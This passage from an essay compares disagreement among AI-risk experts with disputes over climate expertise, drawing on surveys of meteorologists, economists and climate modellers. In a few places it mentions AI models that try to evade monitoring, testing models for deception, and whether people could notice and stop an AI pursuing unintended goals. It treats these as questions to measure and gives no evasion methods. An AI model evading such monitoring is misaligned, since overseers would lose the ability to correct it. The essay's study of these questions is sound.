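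The novice trial suggests that researchers can measure parts of the problem without waiting for a disaster. A laboratory could test how often its monitoring catches a model that tries to evade it, and publish the failures. The results would replace one of the assumed factors of 10 or 100 with a measured one, at least for the models and tricks tested.

Another difference from the AI dispute is that the virologists who led the ferret experiments publicly defended them, whereas Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon have publicly warned about the kind of AI systems they worked on.

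## Climate scientists, weather forecasters and economists

Many of the predictions climate scientists have made since the late 1980s can now be compared with what happened, whereas nobody can yet check who was right about the risk of a laboratory pandemic. Weather forecasters, climate researchers and economists have also answered surveys about global warming. The results help separate four things people might mean by expertise: working near a subject, doing research on it, belonging to a particular discipline, and building the models.

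### Working near the climate and doing research on it

The American Meteorological Society has both weather forecasters and climate researchers among its members. Stenhouse, Maibach and colleagues (2014), in *Meteorologists' Views About Global Warming*, emailed 7,062 of them in the winter of 2011–12, and 1,854 (26%) answered at least part of the survey. Overall, 52% said that global warming was happening and that humans had caused most of it over the past 150 years. The answers varied greatly with the research people had published in the previous five years:

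| Field and recent publications | Respondents | Humans caused most of it | Humans contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate science, mostly on climate | 124 | 78% | 93% |
| Climate science, mostly on other topics | 82 | 71% | 93% |
| Climate science, no publications | 26 | 38% | 65% |
| Meteorology, mostly on climate | 61 | 61% | 79% |
| Meteorology, mostly on other topics | 501 | 57% | 78% |
| Meteorology, no publications | 641 | 35% | 59% |

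Among people who had published nothing, those who called climate science their field answered much like the meteorologists. Among meteorologists who had published, those who wrote mostly about climate differed by only four points from those who wrote about other topics. The climate group had only 61 people, so chance could easily explain that difference. Publishing research on any topic was associated with a larger difference in answers than working on climate was.

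Research may not have caused that difference. Stenhouse and colleagues found that four things predicted people's views: expertise, political ideology, perceived conflict within the society, and perceived consensus, which is the share of climate scientists a person believed accepted human-caused warming. Perceived consensus was the strongest predictor, and ideology came second or tied with it. Expertise was the weakest predictor of views on the causes and harms of warming.

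This comparison may underrate expertise. Someone who reads climate papers learns both the evidence and what other scientists think, so part of the effect of expertise may show up as an effect of perceived consensus. The influence could also run the other way, if people who are already convinced assume that their colleagues agree. Asking about the past 150 years may also have affected the answers, because the evidence of human influence is much stronger for the past 50. Six members wrote in to say they would have answered differently about the shorter period.

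Surveys of AI researchers rarely ask what respondents think their colleagues believe. If AI researchers are like meteorologists, some of those who give a 5% chance of extinction may be repeating what they think is the normal answer in their field. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other people were, so beliefs about peers and risk seem to be linked in AI as well.

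### Models that fail within days

Television forecasters were more doubtful than the society's members as a whole. Columbia Journalism Review's *Hot Air* (2010) describes a 2008 survey of 121 forecasters by Kris Wilson, a former weatherman who taught journalism. Only 24% thought humans had caused most of the recent climate change, and 29% agreed that global warming was a "scam". AlabamaWX's *AMS Survey of Weathercasters on Climate Change* adds that 62% rejected and 19% accepted the statement that climate models reliably predict warming.

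Many sceptical forecasters reasoned from their own work. Wilson told MPR News (*Climate change and the TV meteorologist*, 2010) that sceptics often said "you can't trust the models". Brian Neudorff, a forecaster in Rochester, New York, told Columbia Journalism Review that five weather models could give him five different answers, and asked how accurate climate models could be.

Weather models start from the current state of the air and oceans, and small errors in that starting point grow until the forecast is useless. Columbia Earth Institute's *What Are Climate Models and How Accurate Are They?* (2018) puts the limit for weather forecasts at about two weeks. Climate models predict average conditions over decades, which depend much less on the starting point. In January, a forecaster in Rochester can't say whether it will rain on 4 July, but can be sure that July will be warmer than January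 because the city will get more sunlight. Greenhouse gases also change how much heat the planet keeps, so their effect on the average is easier to predict than next month's storms.

AI engineers may reason similarly when they watch a model fail at a simple task and conclude that such systems could never threaten humanity. Andrew Ng did something like this in 2015, when he took poor translations as evidence that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. But the arguments are similar only in form, and this doesn't show that calm engineers are wrong. Physicists can explain why errors in daily forecasts matter little for long-run averages, while AI researchers have no comparable theory of which failures bear on the risk of catastrophe. A model that makes silly mistakes may be too unreliable to take control of anything, or it may still be good enough at other tasks to be dangerous.

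Experience with weather models also explains only part of the forecasters' doubt. As Columbia Journalism Review points out, distrust of predictions can't explain why some forecasters disputed warming that instruments had already recorded. Inside Climate News' *Why Don't TV Meteorologists Believe in Climate Change?* lists personal politics and a lack of training in climate science as other likely causes. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the culture gap between forecasters and climate scientists a myth, because about three in four forecasters in a later survey trusted climate scientists as a source of information.

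Forecasters' opinions also changed, although weather models still couldn't forecast more than about two weeks ahead. By 2017, around 80% of the television forecasters who answered a national survey said that human-caused climate change was happening, though the surveys used different methods. *2016 Survey of American Meteorological Society Members About Climate Change* (Maibach and Seitter, 2016) found that more than 80% of the society's members held this view. Part of the apparent rise from 52% is due to wording, because the later figure also counts people who thought humans and nature were about equally responsible.

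Columbia Journalism Review found that forecasters who accepted climate science did not necessarily know more about it than those who rejected it, but they were more aware of the limits of their own training. The public did not see those limits clearly either, since two-thirds of Americans trusted television forecasters on global warming, although barely half of those forecasters had a degree in meteorology or a related science. Similarly, the Turing Award shared by Geoffrey Hinton, who fears AI, and Yann LeCun, who is calm about it, is good evidence that both understand neural networks, but weaker evidence that either can predict how governments would handle a dangerous AI.

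### Economists and natural scientists

People who accept the same temperature forecast can still disagree about how much harm it implies. For *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994), the economist William Nordhaus asked 19 experts how much world economic output would be lost under three scenarios: 3°C of warming by 2090, 6°C by 2175, and 6°C by 2090. Natural scientists expected losses 20 to 30 times as large as mainstream economists did.

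Nordhaus had fixed the temperature and the date, so disagreement about how fast the planet would warm can't have caused the gap. The economists stressed how well people adapt, and much of a modern economy takes place indoors. The natural scientists worried more about damage to ecosystems and about sudden changes that nobody could adapt to. The two groups may also have counted different losses. Most of the harm from losing a species, for instance, doesn't show up in economic output. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, complained that such non-market damage had received little attention in economic studies.

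Each group could claim to be the real experts, because economists know more about how farms and companies respond to change, and natural scientists know more about what happens to forests and ice sheets. An economist might conclude that the people who understand the economy best are the least worried about it, and an ecologist could reply that the people who understand nature best are the most worried. The study also had only 19 participants, five of them natural scientists or engineers, so one or two extreme answers could have changed the ratio a lot.

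Later surveys suggest that economists who study climate change have become more worried. In 2015 Peter Howard and Derek Sylvan of the Institute for Policy Integrity, a research centre at New York University, surveyed economists who had published on climate in leading journals. Of the 1,103 people they invited, 365 completed the survey (Howard, 2015). They invited 2,169 to a second survey in 2021, and 738 took part. *74% of economists favor drastic action on climate* (Hiar, 2021) reports that the median respondent in 2021 expected 3°C of warming by 2075 to cost 5% of world output every year. That is about as much as the International Monetary Fund expected the world to lose in 2020 because of the pandemic. PreventionWeb's *Gauging economic consensus on climate change* describes economists as "increasingly alarmed" compared with five years earlier.

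These results don't show that the gap Nordhaus found has closed. Most of the economists he surveyed worked mainly on subjects other than the environment, while Howard and Sylvan surveyed only people who had published on climate change. Economists who think warming will do little harm have less reason to study it. Howard and Sylvan also did not ask natural scientists the same questions.

The economist Robert Pindyck asked both economists and climate scientists how likely climate change was to cause a very large fall in output, and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent it. From their answers he calculated the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The average was at least $200 a tonne, or $80–100 when he left out extreme answers and focused on experts who felt confident. Climate scientists still gave more worrying answers than economists,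 but the cost implied by their answers was only about twice as high. The gap may have narrowed, though cost per tonne and loss of output are different measures, and Pindyck's economists had also published on climate.

Howard and Sylvan (2016) put their respondents' answers into DICE, a model Nordhaus had built to weigh the costs of climate change against the costs of preventing it. They kept the model's structure and changed only the uncertain inputs, and the social cost of carbon rose more than tenfold in most of the cases they tried. People who agree on how a calculation works can therefore get very different results by using different values for a few numbers that the data do not determine, as Ron Fouchier and his critics did when they calculated the risk of a laboratory escape.

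Economists and computer scientists showed no such division in their early forecasts about AI for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

### The people who build climate models

The certainty trough suggests that the makers of a technology know its weaknesses better than the people who use it. Lahsen tested this on general circulation models, the computer simulations that scientists use to project how greenhouse gases will change the climate. For a study published in 2005, she spent time among climate modellers and interviewed them and other atmospheric scientists. She found that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting their own models' shortcomings.

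One reason is that nobody builds a whole climate model alone. The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype* describes one with about 1.5 million lines of code. Someone who writes the cloud simulation relies on colleagues for the oceans and the ice, and so is both a maker and a user of the model. A scientist who spends years measuring real clouds may notice an error the modeller missed. Modellers also have careers invested in the results, and after years of working with a simulated atmosphere they may start to treat it as the real one.

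Climate scientists told The Christian Science Monitor that they constantly question their models. This doesn't contradict Lahsen, because a person can look hard for errors and still miss ones an outsider would notice. Interviews with journalists are also a poor way to find out which errors scientists overlook.

Companies also divide up the work of building large AI models. Someone who prepares the training data may know little about how colleagues test the finished model for deception. If Lahsen's finding carries over to AI, the best judges of a model's faults may include people outside the company who test it extensively. The users who caught climate modellers' errors, however, could compare the simulations with measurements. METR and other outside testers have similar evidence when they can run experiments on an AI system, but a philosopher who reasons about superintelligence does not.

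### Erring towards less drama

Critics of climate scientists often accuse them of exaggerating to win attention and funding. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that scientists instead tend to err "on the side of least drama", because they value restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one.

Their main evidence comes from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 2001 the IPCC predicted that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year on average, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year. Arctic sea ice also shrank faster than the models had predicted, and the IPCC's projections left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release.

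Brysse and colleagues also interviewed scientists about two cases. In February 1992, NASA researchers warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. Late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf. A spokesman said NASA would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". A large Arctic ozone hole formed in 2011.

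The second case concerned the West Antarctic ice sheet, which could raise the sea by several metres if it broke up. Scientists had seen parts of it change faster than the models could simulate. The IPCC therefore left possible changes in ice flow out of the projections in its 2007 report, which gave a range of 18 to 59 cm of sea-level rise by 2100. Soon afterwards individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres. Several scientists who wrote the report said they had made the best judgement possible at the time.

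The evidence for a general bias is weaker than these cases suggest. Several of the reviews that Brysse and colleagues cite used much the same data, so they are not independent confirmations. One of them found that sea level had risen faster than two of three IPCC reports predicted, but more slowly than the first report's central estimate. Even if each report's prediction were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least two of the three would be too low half the time. The first report also predicted too much warming, and later ones were roughly right about temperature. On hurricanes, the IPCC's claims were slightly stronger than those of a later group of experts. Brysse and colleagues admit that they studied only a small share of climate predictions and that the underestimates could have other causes, such as processes that speed up as the planet warms.

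The proposed mechanism could still matter even if the bias is small. Suppose a scientist thinks the sea will rise by anything from 20 to 100 cm, with every value equally likely. If critics punish each centimetre of overestimate *c* times as severely as each centimetre of underestimate, the safest number to publish is the one whose chance of being too high is

1 ÷ (1 + c).

If *c* is 3, that chance is 25%, and the scientist should publish 40 cm. A colleague with the same beliefs, whose critics are three times as hard on underestimates as on overestimates, should publish 80 cm. The two scientists differ only in which mistake would draw more criticism, but a reader would think they disagreed about how much the sea will rise.

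AI researchers may face similar pressures. A professor who fears looking like a crackpot has reason to state a low risk, while a safety researcher may fear failing to warn people. Anonymous surveys should reduce both effects, although people who have moderated their claims for years may come to believe the moderate version. Official assessments may also be more restrained than other sources. Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* argues that the climate movement was once open about uncertainty but began to deny it. Most of the starkest warnings about AI have appeared in posts, interviews and videos, which are made without a panel of cautious co-authors.

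Brysse and colleagues could look for a bias only because satellites and tide gauges had recorded sea level. In AI, forecasters have underestimated models in mathematics and overestimated them in the biology laboratory, so their record does not show whether they overestimate or underestimate the risk of catastrophe.

### Who is an expert on AI catastrophe

Stenhouse and colleagues counted people as more expert if they had published on climate change. A sceptic could object that people who think warming is dangerous are more likely to study it, just as worried people are more likely to become AI safety researchers. But climate science has evidence that does not depend on who chose the career. Thermometers show a warming trend, and researchers share physical models that anyone with the training can examine. Those models have successfully forecast global average temperatures for decades (Science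 Feedback, *PragerU post by Happer uses flawed reasoning to claim that climate models*). How far such successes support the models' other predictions is still debated, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Climate Science*.

In the meteorologists' survey, people with more research experience were also more likely to think humans had contributed to warming. 59% of meteorologists who published nothing thought so, compared with 93% of climate scientists who published mostly on climate. AI safety researchers don't agree this widely about the size of the risk, so someone who decided to trust them would still have to choose which ones to believe.

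The risk also depends on several questions that belong to different fields:

| Question | Who knows most about it | How people could check their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| How capable will AI become, and when? | Frontier-laboratory researchers, forecasters who follow technical trends | Test results, often within months |
| Will AI pursue goals that nobody intended? | Safety researchers who study how models behave | Experiments on current models, which later ones may not resemble |
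| Would people notice and stop it? | Computer security specialists, outside testers | Trials that measure how often safeguards fail |
| Could it then cause a catastrophe? | Biologists, military planners, people who run power grids | Trials of single steps |
| How would companies and governments respond? | Political scientists, economists, historians | Past crises, which differ from this one in many ways |

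An engineer may be the best person to answer the first question but no better than a well-read outsider at answering the last. Anyone who gives a single figure for the risk has to answer all five, usually relying on other people's knowledge for most of them. Like the experts Nordhaus interviewed, people may give the most weight to the part they understand best.

The first question is the easiest to check, but it may not be the one people disagree about most. Both sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration expected very capable AI by 2100. Most of their disagreement about catastrophe must therefore have come from when they expected that AI to arrive and from the other four questions, on which experts get much less feedback.

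Engineers, safety researchers and outside theorists could build a track record on parts of those questions by forecasting how often safeguards will fail. The virologists' poor predictions about the biology trial suggest that job titles are a poor substitute for such a record.
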